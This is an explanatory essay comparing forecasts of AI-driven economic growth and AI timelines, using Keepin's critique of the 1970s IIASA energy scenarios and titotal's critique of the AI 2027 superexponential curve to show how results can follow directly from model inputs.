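The model is probably least reliable near full automation, where growth is also fastest. Once AI can do every task, investment can produce labour just as it produces machines, so a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. The modellers acknowledge that this treats software as a perfect substitute for people even in physical work, where it would probably need robots. They also keep the list of tasks fixed, so no new human work appears to replace the old. On the other hand, progress in technology outside AI would make growth faster still. The modellers recommend treating the results as a qualitative description of what could happen.

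The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model at Epoch AI's invitation, called it "an impressive achievement" and recommended publication. His most important criticism was that the model fixes the parameter that sets how much tasks depend on each other. AI that does routine work can make an experienced employee more valuable, while later AI might replace or supervise the same employee. Golub suspected that many of the model's qualitative predictions would be fragile if this parameter changed over time or differed between industries. If so, advising people to read the model qualitatively doesn't solve the problem.

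Golub also questioned whether real companies would invest less in research than the planner does. They might invest more, because each wants to reach a monopoly first and none bears the risks that AI imposes on everyone else.

### One formula, two forecasts

Acemoglu's calculation starts from the idea that if AI makes a small part of the economy cheaper, total factor productivity rises by that part's share of the economy multiplied by the cost saving. Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. The calculation includes no planner and no feedback.

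Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula later in 2024 with different inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* puts the two sets of numbers side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
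| Average saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |

Multiplying Acemoglu's first two inputs gives 4.6% of the economy, and multiplying the other two gives an average cost saving of 14.4%. The product of these two results is the ten-year gain of 0.66%. Aghion and Bunel's inputs give 30% and 22.8%, which implies a gain of about 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly what Acemoglu expected in ten years. No single input differs by more than a factor of three, so a reader could find every number in the table fairly reasonable and miss that the forecasts differ tenfold.

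Both calculations are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe what people expected of AI in 2024. Progress since then has most changed the share of tasks AI could affect and the saving on each one, because both depend on what AI can do. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 would mean a 75% saving in labour, compared with Acemoglu's 27%. The gain is self-reported and comes from one unusually exposed occupation, so it isn't a suitable input for the whole economy, but it does make 27% look low for software.

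Anthropic researchers made a broader estimate by studying how people used Claude at work. TIME reported their calculation that the models then available could raise US labour productivity by 1.8% a year. With labour's share at 60%, that is about 1.1% a year in total factor productivity, around sixteen times Acemoglu's figure. The researchers assumed that everyone who could benefit from AI would adopt it within ten years. Better AI makes more tasks worth automating, but businesses may still be slow to reorganize around it, which is the strongest remaining argument for Acemoglu's low figure.

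### Why the remaining tasks matter so much

Suppose software accounts for 2% of the value of an economy's output. If software became free and unlimited while everything else stayed the same, people would be only about 2% richer, because they would still need as many builders and nurses as before. Economists call this the weak-link argument, and it applies whenever tasks are complements.

How much weak links limit output depends on what displaced workers do. The table shows the most that output could rise if AI supplied unlimited labour for every task it can do. It assumes that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, all tasks are equally important, and other capital and technology don't change.

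| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers do nothing else | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

These are limits on the level of output, but a growth forecast also depends on how fast output reaches that level. If AI automated 90% of tasks in ten years and displaced workers did nothing else, the tenfold gain would amount to growth of 26% a year. Spread over fifty years, the same gain is 4.7% a year. A model can therefore contain weak links and still produce explosive growth, as *GATE* does. To rule out a fast forecast, a sceptic has to argue both that bottlenecks exist and that AI will get through them slowly.

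Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make that argument from US history. They estimate that machines have improved at the tasks they do at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Growth therefore comes largely from handing tasks over to machines. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would not have happened. To find out which tasks businesses automated and when, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic.

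They then ran the model forward, with automation producing new ideas, which produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of the whole economy, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If instead the whole economy automates as the computer industry did, the equations give infinite incomes around 2060. In this model, weak links therefore delay explosive growth but don't prevent it. Both runs base their pace of automation on the past, and people disagree about whether AI will follow that pace.

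Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks differing views of weak links explain most of the divide. Coey quoted two results from Jones and Tonetti's paper, that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. Coey was writing earlier in March, and these results differ from those in the paper's 29 March version. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary.

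Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) responds to Jones's analysis. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while the fastest scenario Jones considers, according to the post, has 13% by then. The blogger finds much of the analysis sensible, but expects automation to come earlier and questions how tightly the tasks not yet automated will constrain growth.

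AI's risks could arrive quickly even if growth is slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a chain breaks at its weakest link, so someone who uses AI to hack the financial system could do great harm long before AI has automated most of the economy.

### The case against double-digit growth

Standard economic theory gives some support to forecasts of explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed the arguments and found that growth models often predict it by default once AI can replace people at most or all tasks. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that theory allows it and accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they argue that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline.

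They recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the annual growth rate. Becoming twice as rich requires 4.7% growth a year, while becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6%. Another 15 years at 16.6% would make people a hundred times as rich as today. The calculation is useful because 15% growth sounds less extraordinary than the incomes it implies. But it isn't evidence about AI, and people's sense of a plausible income in 2041 comes from a world without advanced AI.

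The main part of their case is a list of five assumptions that they think must all hold for double-digit growth:

- AI automates tasks quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending a large share of their money on the things AI automates. If those things become cheap, spending may shift to personal services or scarce physical goods, which is the weak-link argument from the customer's side.
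- Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so technology advances explosively.

Each of these could fail, and all five are less likely to hold together than any one is alone. But it isn't clear that all five are necessary. In Anthropic's economic model, described below, growth reaches 15% a year even though AI does no physical work and faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity. The modellers assume rapid progress in AI itself, which might well depend on automated research. Still, the example suggests that a burst of double-digit growth, as opposed to decades of it, doesn't require all five.

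Moll has also bet against explosive growth. Under the terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At these odds, MacAskill's side profits on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and Moll's side profits if it is below. Neither side therefore has to be confident. Someone who thought explosive growth had a 15% chance should take Moll's side, even though that would be a very large chance for a finance ministry to ignore.

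Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may have held different beliefs before they considered AI. If so, each new AI result could change both groups' views and still leave much of their disagreement unresolved.

### What separates Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, run one model of the US economy with three sets of assumptions. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, and the Jones among them is the same economist who argues that weak links will slow growth. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. MIT Stone Center sets out the inputs that determine the productivity gain, shown here with the resulting GDP:

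| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of cases in which people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain in each case | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| **GDP in 2030 compared with no AI** | **1.6% higher** | **8.3% higher** | **32% higher** |

The modest inputs are close to Acemoglu's. As in the comparison with Aghion and Bunel, no input changes by much more than a factor of three between the modest and extreme columns, but together the changes raise the direct effect on productivity about twentyfold, to 13.4% by 2030 in the extreme scenario. Much of the remaining rise in GDP comes from additional capital, because AI makes machines and computers more worthwhile to own.

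Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes two more assumptions in the extreme scenario that have large effects on workers: AI works almost entirely on its own, and it creates essentially no new jobs to replace those it takes. In this scenario, nearly one in five workers in office and professional occupations is unemployed by 2030. Wages in those occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages elsewhere are 34% higher. Labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

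Growth could exceed the 15% rate in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues leave out robots and some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model can't produce an intelligence explosion whatever numbers the user enters. It also can't produce a recession in which unemployed people spend less and cause further job losses, which would lower growth. Korinek and colleagues stop their scenarios at 2030 largely because they don't model the automation of physical work.

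They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. Entering the median answers into the model produced a result close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures public expectations, but the respondents had no special knowledge of AI's future abilities.

According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on. GDP may be a poor early indicator, since almost all the divergence in GDP between the scenarios comes after 2027. The inputs should diverge sooner, particularly how often people use AI for the tasks it can do.

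### Parameters, structure and what GDP measures

Acemoglu disagrees with Aghion and Bunel about parameters, and Anthropic's scenarios also differ only in parameters. Business surveys and measurements of time saved can narrow such disagreements fairly quickly. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is also a parameter, but it is much harder to measure. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. If the elasticity is above 1, tasks are substitutes and the weak-link argument, which is the strongest argument for slow growth, no longer holds. Economists have measured this elasticity only for categories much coarser than the tasks in their models.

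Changing a model's parameters can't resolve structural disagreements. If AI could profitably do every task and cut labour costs to zero, Acemoglu's formula, with labour's share at 57%, would give a productivity gain of 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. The formula is meant for small changes and is unreliable at this extreme, but adjusting only its inputs would never produce double-digit annual productivity growth. *GATE* is biased the other way because it assumes that AI will eventually be able to do everything. It also assumes there will be enough demand for the extra output, whereas Moll and Imas count demand among the things that could fail. A critic has to change the equations to test either model on these points.

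Some of the remaining disagreement is about what GDP measures. People who use AI at home may benefit a great deal without adding much to GDP, and Moll and Imas note that measured growth may miss some of AI's benefits. In an extreme example reported by the newsletter Import AI, economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada valued the US AI economy at about $250 billion in 2025 and estimated that it was growing by around 2,600% a year after adjustment for quality. They found that little of this growth shows up in conventional GDP statistics. A forecast that AI will transform daily life and a forecast of 4% GDP growth could therefore both be right.

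The people who bet on growth specified one official data series in advance and agreed to appoint an arbiter if the government stops publishing it. They also agreed to divide output by the number of humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems as part of the population.

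## When results are already in the inputs: the IIASA energy study

Acemoglu's forecast comes from multiplying four numbers, so anyone can see that it depends entirely on them, but this kind of dependence is much harder to see in a large model. IIASA's global energy study is a well-documented case because a critic inside the institute worked out by hand how much of the study's results came straight from the inputs.

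The study ran from 1973 to 1980 and involved more than 140 scientists from about 20 countries. Keepin estimated that it took at least 225 person-years and had a research budget of $6.5 million, which he considered conservative. He had come to IIASA in 1981 to study its energy models, but found enough wrong with them that he dropped that work and wrote a critique. He praised the study for assembling consistent data on every region of the world, and criticized only its two scenarios and the conclusions that its leader, Wolf Häfele, drew from them.

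### Three models and two scenarios

The modellers divided the world into seven regions and used three linked models for each. MEDEE-2 converted assumptions about population, economic growth and lifestyles into demand for energy. MESSAGE, which like MARKAL minimizes cost within set limits, then calculated the energy supply for the next 50 years. IMPACT estimated the investment, labour, land and water that this supply would require. In a diagram that the group published widely, the results are fed back to correct the economic assumptions, and the process repeats until everything is consistent.

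The high scenario assumed faster economic growth than the low scenario. The modellers did not offer either as a forecast, but Häfele drew conclusions from them that he called "robust", meaning they should hold even if the assumptions are somewhat wrong. In both scenarios, nuclear power would supply close to 23% of the world's energy in 2030. Coal use would grow as much as fivefold, and the world would also need dirty fuels from tar sands and oil shale on an unprecedented scale. Keepin calculated that the nuclear projection meant finishing a 1,000-megawatt plant every four to six days for fifty years.

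*Energy in a Finite World* (Anderer, McDonald and Nakicenovic, 1981), the study's summary volume, admitted that the team could not defend its views on energy policy on objective scientific grounds alone, but in the foreword the institute's leaders assured readers that the team had taken special care to distinguish its "visions" from its calculations. Keepin's work showed how hard it was to draw that distinction.

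### Rebuilding the scenarios by hand

Keepin treated the three models as a black box. He took the projected demand for electricity and liquid fuels as given and looked up the costs and limits that the modellers had entered. He then used a calculator to combine these into rough projections, which he called "scenariettes". If the models' calculations added much to the inputs, their output should have been quite different from his scenariettes.

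The simplest comparison is for coal in the region made up of Western Europe, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and Israel. The modellers had entered a limit on how much coal this region could mine each year. The table compares that limit with the coal mined in the published high scenario, in gigawatt-years (the energy one gigawatt supplies over a year).

| Year | Limit on coal mining (input) | Coal mined (output) |
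|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 550 | 550 |
| 1990 | 650 | 650 |
| 2000 | 800 | 800 |
| 2010 | 950 | 950 |
| 2020 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2030 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

To produce this scenariette, Keepin only had to copy the limit.

Projecting oil production took some arithmetic, because the modellers had sorted the oil into cost categories. The same region had 17,480 gigawatt-years of the cheapest oil. Keepin assumed that the region would pump as much as the yearly limits allowed, using the cheapest oil first. By the end of the five-year period labelled 2015, it would have pumped about 16,880 gigawatt-years, leaving 600 in the cheapest category. Spread over the next five years, that would supply about 120 a year. The limit for that period was 260 a year, so the other 140 would come from the next category. The published scenario followed this projection almost exactly, apart from small differences in imports.

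For electricity, Keepin ranked power plants by cost and used each type up to its limit until supply met demand. Hydropower came first at $85 per kilowatt-year, followed by conventional nuclear reactors at $136, fast breeder reactors at $143 and coal plants at about $153. In most cases the limits came from a formula:

new capacity allowed per year = γ × the amount allowed in the previous period + g

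The modellers chose γ (gamma), g and the starting date. For an advanced type of coal plant in North America, they set both γ and g to 2, so the limit rose from 2 gigawatts a year in 1995 to 6, 14, 30 and eventually 510 gigawatts a year in 2030. The breeder's rapid growth in the scenarios came from the same formula. Keepin's projection for electricity matched the high scenario until 2010, after which the two differed somewhat because MESSAGE includes a penalty for leaving too many coal plants idle.

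One possible explanation was that the high scenario strained the energy system so much that everything ran at its limit. Keepin therefore checked the low scenario and found nearly the same agreement.

The loop in the diagram barely changed the inputs. Results from IMPACT never went back into the economic assumptions, because that link existed only "in theory", according to the technical report. The report's two examples of revisions for this region concerned heating fuels. Technology costs and the limits on resources and construction stayed outside the loop.

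The coal limit may still be right, but the model adds no evidence that the region will mine 1,000 gigawatt-years a year, so a reader who doubts the figure has to ask how the modellers chose the limit. The technical report gave few details of how the team arrived at its "guesstimates".

### A cost advantage of three dollars

Keepin then did a sensitivity analysis, measuring how much the results would change if uncertain inputs were slightly different. He looked first at the fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes, so it is attractive if uranium becomes scarce.

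In the high scenario for the region in the coal example, conventional reactors are $7 per kilowatt-year cheaper than breeders until 2005. Then the cheap uranium runs out. The price of uranium jumps from $66 to $110 per kilogram, and the cost of conventional nuclear power rises from $136 to $146. The breeder, at $143, is now $3, or about 2%, cheaper. From then on, the region builds breeders as fast as the limit allows.

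Raising the breeder's assumed cost by 2.5% would have removed this advantage. The timing also depended on a guess about uranium. In the low scenario for Latin America, the modellers counted only 1.6% of the region's uranium as cheap. If they had counted 8.7%, the price jump would have come after 2030 and the scenario would have contained no breeders.

In the low scenario for southern Asia and most of sub-Saharan Africa, the breeder's role depended on an input that was missing from the documentation. Using the documented costs, Keepin found a mix of power plants without breeders that cost $119.2 billion, less than the $120.4 billion for the published mix. He then found that the computer's input file listed a much lower cost for coal plants during the first 25 years, which made the published mix cheaper.

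### Why the cheapest mix flips

MESSAGE is a linear program, a method for finding the lowest or highest value of a sum when the limits are also simple sums. With two technologies, the problem is:

minimize c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, where x₁ + x₂ = D, x₁ ≤ L₁ and x₂ ≤ L₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of energy from each technology and cannot be negative. The technologies have unit costs c₁ and c₂ and limits L₁ and L₂, and D is demand. The solution uses as much of the cheaper technology as its limit allows, no matter how much cheaper it is, and fills any remaining demand with the other.

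Suppose demand is 100 units, breeders cost $143, conventional reactors cost $146 and either could supply everything. The solution is 100 units from breeders. If the breeder's cost rises by 2.5%, to about $146.60, the solution is 100 units from conventional reactors, although switching saves only 0.4%. Real power companies would probably build some of each, since costs vary from place to place and nobody knows them exactly decades ahead.

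If each technology can supply at most 60 units, the same change in cost only moves the mix from 60 and 40 to 40 and 60. Tight limits therefore make a linear program look more stable than it is. They also make its output resemble its inputs, so the two problems Keepin found are closely related. The scenarios matched the limits where these were tight, but tiny differences in cost could determine the mix wherever the limits allowed more than one.

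In his most dramatic example, Keepin made a larger change to the low scenario for North America, raising the cost of nuclear power by 16% and the limit on coal mining by what he described as 7%. By his calculation, nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 fell from 77% to zero, while coal's rose from 8% to 85%. A 16% increase was plausible. By 1982, the actual costs of nuclear and coal power were both more than double the study's figures, after inflation, and in most countries the cost of building nuclear plants was rising faster.

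The study's test of electricity costs could not have revealed the problem, because the modellers doubled all the costs together, which left their ranking unchanged. In 1975, researchers at the institute had tested an early version of the model by varying the cost of individual technologies and fuels, and found that a technology's share of energy supply could range from nothing to over 70%. Keepin found no mention of this work in the final report.

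### The modellers' reply

Häfele and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios? A Rebuttal* (1984). They mainly argued that Keepin had misunderstood the purpose of the models. They said the IIASA team wanted to describe several possible futures in detail and make sure that each was consistent, whereas physicists can use a model to predict and economists can use one to project trends a few years ahead. They also said the modellers already knew that linear programs flip between options, and that a solution looks trivial once found ("There is nothing easier than a solved problem").

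They also defended the work behind the inputs, which other people had to do before Keepin could copy the results. To set the coal limit for his example region, the team had to ask coal experts how much Western Europe could mine, and had to avoid counting Australian and South African coal as European. Import limits depended on how much coal other regions would be willing to export and how much their harbours could handle.

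Häfele and Rogner considered the tight limits an important finding. A single rich country might assume that it could always import more fuel, but the world as a whole could not, and very few combinations of supply and demand were feasible. Schrattenholzer (1984), one of the modellers, describes how this came about in *Experience with the Operation of an Energy Model Set*. In about 1977, there were serious doubts that the world could meet its future energy demand. The modellers therefore cared more about finding any consistent solution than about finding the cheapest one. They raised the supply limits and lowered the demand projections until the two met, which left very little room for optimization.

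Keepin had complained that the analysts revised key assumptions in their heads, through an informal, undocumented process. Häfele and Rogner answered, "We consider this a virtue, not a vice". They pointed out that they had never claimed to have closed the loop formally and that the documentation had been good enough for Keepin to rebuild the results. They also argued that the revisions were systematic because the team drew on its earlier studies of resources and technologies. Schrattenholzer likewise came to see human control of each step as an advantage, because a fully automatic run would have made it harder to trace results back to inputs.

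The team defended the breeder using work done outside the model. Its resource studies had concluded that conventional reactors could rely on the available uranium only until about 2020 or 2030. The team did not want a scenario that looked fine in 2030 and ran out of fuel soon afterwards, so it regarded the small cost advantage as a reasonable way to represent a real constraint. This may well have been good planning, but the case for breeders depended on the resource studies, and the model's results did not independently support it.

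Finally, Häfele and Rogner saw the critique as part of an older argument about large- and small-scale energy systems. They refused to tell poor countries to make do with a small fraction of the energy that North Americans used. Keepin had said he was taking no position on energy policy. A reader could share Häfele and Rogner's concern for poor countries and still doubt the scenarios.

### What the rerun showed

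Häfele and Rogner ran Keepin's North American example in MESSAGE, which Keepin had not done. The table shows how much nuclear electricity each calculation gives for 2030. Total demand is 640 gigawatt-years in every case.

| Calculation | Nuclear electricity in 2030 (gigawatt-years) | Share of all electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Published low scenario | 491 | 77% |
| Keepin's hand calculation | 0 | 0% |
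| Rerun with nuclear costs up 16% and coal limit up 7% | 160 | 25% |
| Rerun with nuclear costs up 16% and Keepin's actual coal limits | 17 | 3% |

The last two rows differ because Keepin's 7% was misleading. He needed extra coal only towards the end of the 50 years, but he expressed it as a share of all the coal the region could mine over the whole period. In 2030, he raised the limit by almost 40%, from 2,000 to about 2,790 gigawatt-years. Häfele and Rogner were right that this was not a minor change.

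Keepin's method also had a weakness. His appendix shows that, with the higher nuclear costs, his mix of nuclear and coal plants cost $718.1 billion and the published mix cost $719.8 billion. This proves only that the published mix was no longer the cheapest, not that his was. The rerun's solution kept some nuclear power.

However, the rerun supports much of Keepin's case. With the coal limit raised by only 7%, a 16% increase in nuclear costs cut nuclear electricity by two thirds and breeder electricity by almost 90%. A planner deciding whether to spend billions on breeders would want to know that. The example covers one region and one scenario, so it doesn't establish how far the worldwide nuclear share would have fallen. But it shows that the study needed to test the relative costs of power plants before Häfele could call its nuclear projections robust.

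The rerun doesn't rebut the scenariettes, because changing an input can't show that the original output contained more than the original inputs. Häfele and Rogner largely accepted the agreement between inputs and outputs and explained why they thought it harmless. Their explanation holds for the limited claim that the scenarios were consistent. They reported that Keepin had suggested in one discussion that coal could replace nuclear power in a region where coal mining and imports had already reached their limits, and the model was useful for catching this. But as Wynne pointed out, consistency rules out only one way in which assumptions could be wrong.

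### Judgement presented as calculation

When Keepin presented his findings at the institute, some colleagues treated him as a bright but naive newcomer who had discovered what everybody in the field already knew. Wynne, who also worked there, compared this response with the study's publications and with the views of other experts. He found that the publications described the models as important, and that experts elsewhere were surprised by how little the models contributed.

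The word "iteration" caused some of the confusion. Wynne used it for a process in which a fixed rule uses each result to correct the next inputs. He distinguished this from re-running a model, where analysts change the inputs as they see fit until they are satisfied with the output. Readers of the study would reasonably have expected iteration, and therefore some protection against the analysts' biases, but the analysts had mostly re-run the models. In April 1983, the energy group published a new diagram of how it had written the scenarios. It shows the models in a minor role and the analysts revising their own estimates.

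Wynne thought scientists can ask for the public's trust in two ways. They can show their methods in enough detail for others to test, and then they have to let outsiders check the work. Or they can rely on experts' trained judgement, as in a skilled craft, and then they need a good record and institutions that people trust. Wynne argued that the IIASA team tried to get the benefits of both without accepting the obligations of either. Häfele had written in *Science* that the aim was to understand "the factual basis of the energy problem", but when Keepin questioned the calculations, the team defended its judgement.

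Keepin and Wynne drew somewhat different lessons. *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984), the published version of Keepin's critique, concluded that the study's findings were based on opinion despite their appearance of rigour. Wynne objected to how the team had presented its opinions. Wynne's lesson is more useful for long-range models, since no team could remove judgement from a fifty-year projection. But a finance minister who hears that a computer model found breeder reactors are needed will give that advice more weight than the same experts' opinion, and in this case the model gave little reason to do so.

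### Two tests for any model

Keepin's methods apply to any model with published inputs, whether it projects power plants or AI progress.

To test whether a result is already in the inputs, a critic can make the simplest projection the inputs allow, without the model's equations, and compare it with the published output. If the two agree, the discussion should move to the evidence for those inputs, and the modellers can't cite the output as further evidence. If they differ, the critic should look for the equation that causes the difference. Agreement is not a defect in itself, and a one-page calculation is easier to check than a model with thousands of inputs.

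A critic can test whether a conclusion is robust by listing the uncertain inputs that matter to it, changing them by plausible amounts and rerunning the model. The critic should also change the costs or growth rates of competing options relative to each other, because moving them all together can hide a reversal, and loosen any limits that the output closely follows. A hand calculation can help the critic decide where to look, but the final answer should come from the full model, as the dispute over North America showed. If a plausible change reverses the conclusion, the modellers should say that the conclusion depends on that input. The real world is sometimes just as sensitive, so the critic also has to check whether the reversal comes from the equations, as it does when a linear program switches abruptly between options.

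A critic can apply both tests as soon as the inputs are public. Comparing the scenarios with newer projections, as Schrattenholzer (1992) did in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992*, meant waiting eleven years.

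## Finding the assumptions that decide an AI forecast

Keepin had to work through tables of fuel costs and mining limits to learn how much of the IIASA scenarios came straight from their inputs. A reader can check this for part of the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* with a single division.

The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, were unsure what shape METR's time horizon trend would take on the way to a superhuman coder, so their simulations used several. In about 45% of runs the curve was "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters described this rule only in words. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, worked out the equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

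### An infinite time horizon in 45 months

Let T0 be the time the first doubling takes and α (alpha) the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The second doubling takes T0 × (1 − α), the third takes T0 × (1 − α)², and so on. Adding up this series gives the time for n doublings:

t = T0 × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero and t approaches T0/α. The forecasters' central values were 4.5 months for T0 and 0.1 for α, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The forecast came out in April 2025, so the time horizon becomes infinite in January 2029. The equation has no sensible solution after that date, and when titotal entered the year 2030, the result was a complex number.

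T0/α does not depend on the starting time horizon. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is a horizon of ten years, or about 20,000 working hours. AI systems in early 2025 had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Getting from there to ten years takes about 16 doublings, which the curve completes in 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, roughly the time light takes to cross a room, would take 52 doublings, but the curve completes them in 45 months. The table repeats the calculation for other values of α.

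| α | Months to a ten-year horizon from 15 minutes | Months to a ten-year horizon from 15 nanoseconds | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (steady exponential) | 73 | 234 | never |
| 0.05 | 51 | 84 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 37 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.15 | 28 | 30 | 30 |

The absurdly low starting point delays the result by more than 13 years on a steady exponential, but by only eight months with α at 0.1. The threshold hardly matters either. Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months of work, 80 times lower than Lifland's, but the curve reaches it only about eight months sooner.

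The full simulation also let AI speed up research along the way, which brought the dates forward, and more than half of the runs used other curves. The starting point did affect the overall forecast. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for the superhuman coder was 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

The forecasters drew T0 at random, with an 80% chance of a value between 2.5 and 9 months, but used fixed values for α and the starting horizon. Fixing the starting horizon made little difference on this curve. Fixing α was a more serious omission, because raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halves the time to a ten-year horizon. Lifland added uncertainty about α in a later version.

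### Reasons for the curve

The AI Futures Project defended its approach later in 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. One of its arguments is that an AI that can do tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. The AI Futures Model also rests on this argument. Lifland acknowledged that growth might stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, but thought such a sudden change unlikely.

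The other argument is that later doublings require different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and getting better at noticing and correcting mistakes. Lifland expected these planning skills to carry over from one long task to another, making later doublings easier. But titotal pointed out that AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones, which could make later doublings harder.

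Neither of Lifland's arguments gives α a value, even if both are right. To get one, Lifland estimated how much harder some doublings are than others, without looking at what the estimates implied for the model. Comparing hour-long with week-long tasks gave an α of about 0.07, and comparing week-long with year-long tasks gave about 0.3. Lifland settled on 0.08 for the next model, partly because 0.3 fitted past data badly. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, task length reaches infinity after 64 months with an α of 0.07 and after 15 months with 0.3. Lifland called these estimates rough intuitions, but also substantial evidence given how little else there was.

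The group had a good answer to the nanosecond example. In its view, the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. At 15 nanoseconds, AI would be about 36 doublings short of where it was in early 2025. Extending the 10% rule backwards, we find that the first of those doublings would take 16 years and the horizon would become infinite after about 163 years.

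This makes the curve more reasonable, but it also makes the forecast depend almost entirely on α and the current doubling time of horizons. By December 2025 the group had raised its estimate of that doubling time to between 5.5 and 6 months. Together with an α of 0.08, this increases the time until the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to between 69 and 75, so two modest revisions to the inputs add at least two years.

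### Varying one input at a time

Dividing T0 by α works because the curve has few parts. In a larger model, modellers usually find the inputs that matter with a sensitivity analysis. In the simplest kind, they change one input, hold the others at their central values and record how far the result moves.

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, kept the superexponential curve but applied it to effective compute instead of time. Thomas Kwa of METR reported in February 2026 that changing the factor by which each doubling of the time horizon gets easier (1 − α) could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this factor precisely. He expected direct measures such as coding uplift, which the AI Futures Project now prefers, to give much narrower ranges.

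Kwa's eight-parameter alternative doesn't use time horizons. In this model, software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year. The share of AI research that AI can do, f, rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%. People do only the remaining work, so their effort on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). That factor is 2 when AI can do half the work and 100 when it can do 99%.

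Kwa chose several of these assumptions to make progress slower. The model has no superexponential curve, no full automation and no AI with better research judgement than people. Even so, the median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, and by 2035 most simulations show research output 300 to 3,000 times higher. AI research could therefore be almost fully automated in the early 2030s even if the superexponential curve is wrong.

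The result is less independent than it looks, because Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took the parameter ranges from other timelines models and asking people. The exercise took about 15 hours. Someone who expects slow progress would probably dispute the fivefold annual gain in software efficiency, or the assumption that AI could already do a quarter to a half of the research in January 2026.

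Kwa also ran a sensitivity analysis, fixing one parameter at a series of values while drawing the others at random. The two parameters that delayed automation most were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to take over further tasks. Raising the first close to the top of its range gave an automation date of 2034. Raising the second pushed the date to 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation required AI to become at least 37 times more efficient. Kwa concluded that a date after 2036 would need high values of both. A chart that varies one parameter at a time can't show how much later the date would be if both were high.

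### Why single changes miss interactions

An interaction occurs when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Suppose an intelligence explosion happens if and only if returns to software research are high and AI researchers can make progress without more chips. Suppose also that each condition has a 50% chance of holding, independently of the other, so the chance of an explosion is 25%. A modeller who starts from a central case where neither condition holds, and changes only one at a time, will never see an explosion. The results would wrongly suggest that neither condition matters.

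A variance-based analysis avoids this by changing all the inputs at once, over many runs, and asking how much of the variation in the result disappears when one input is known. For an input X and a result Y, the index is

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

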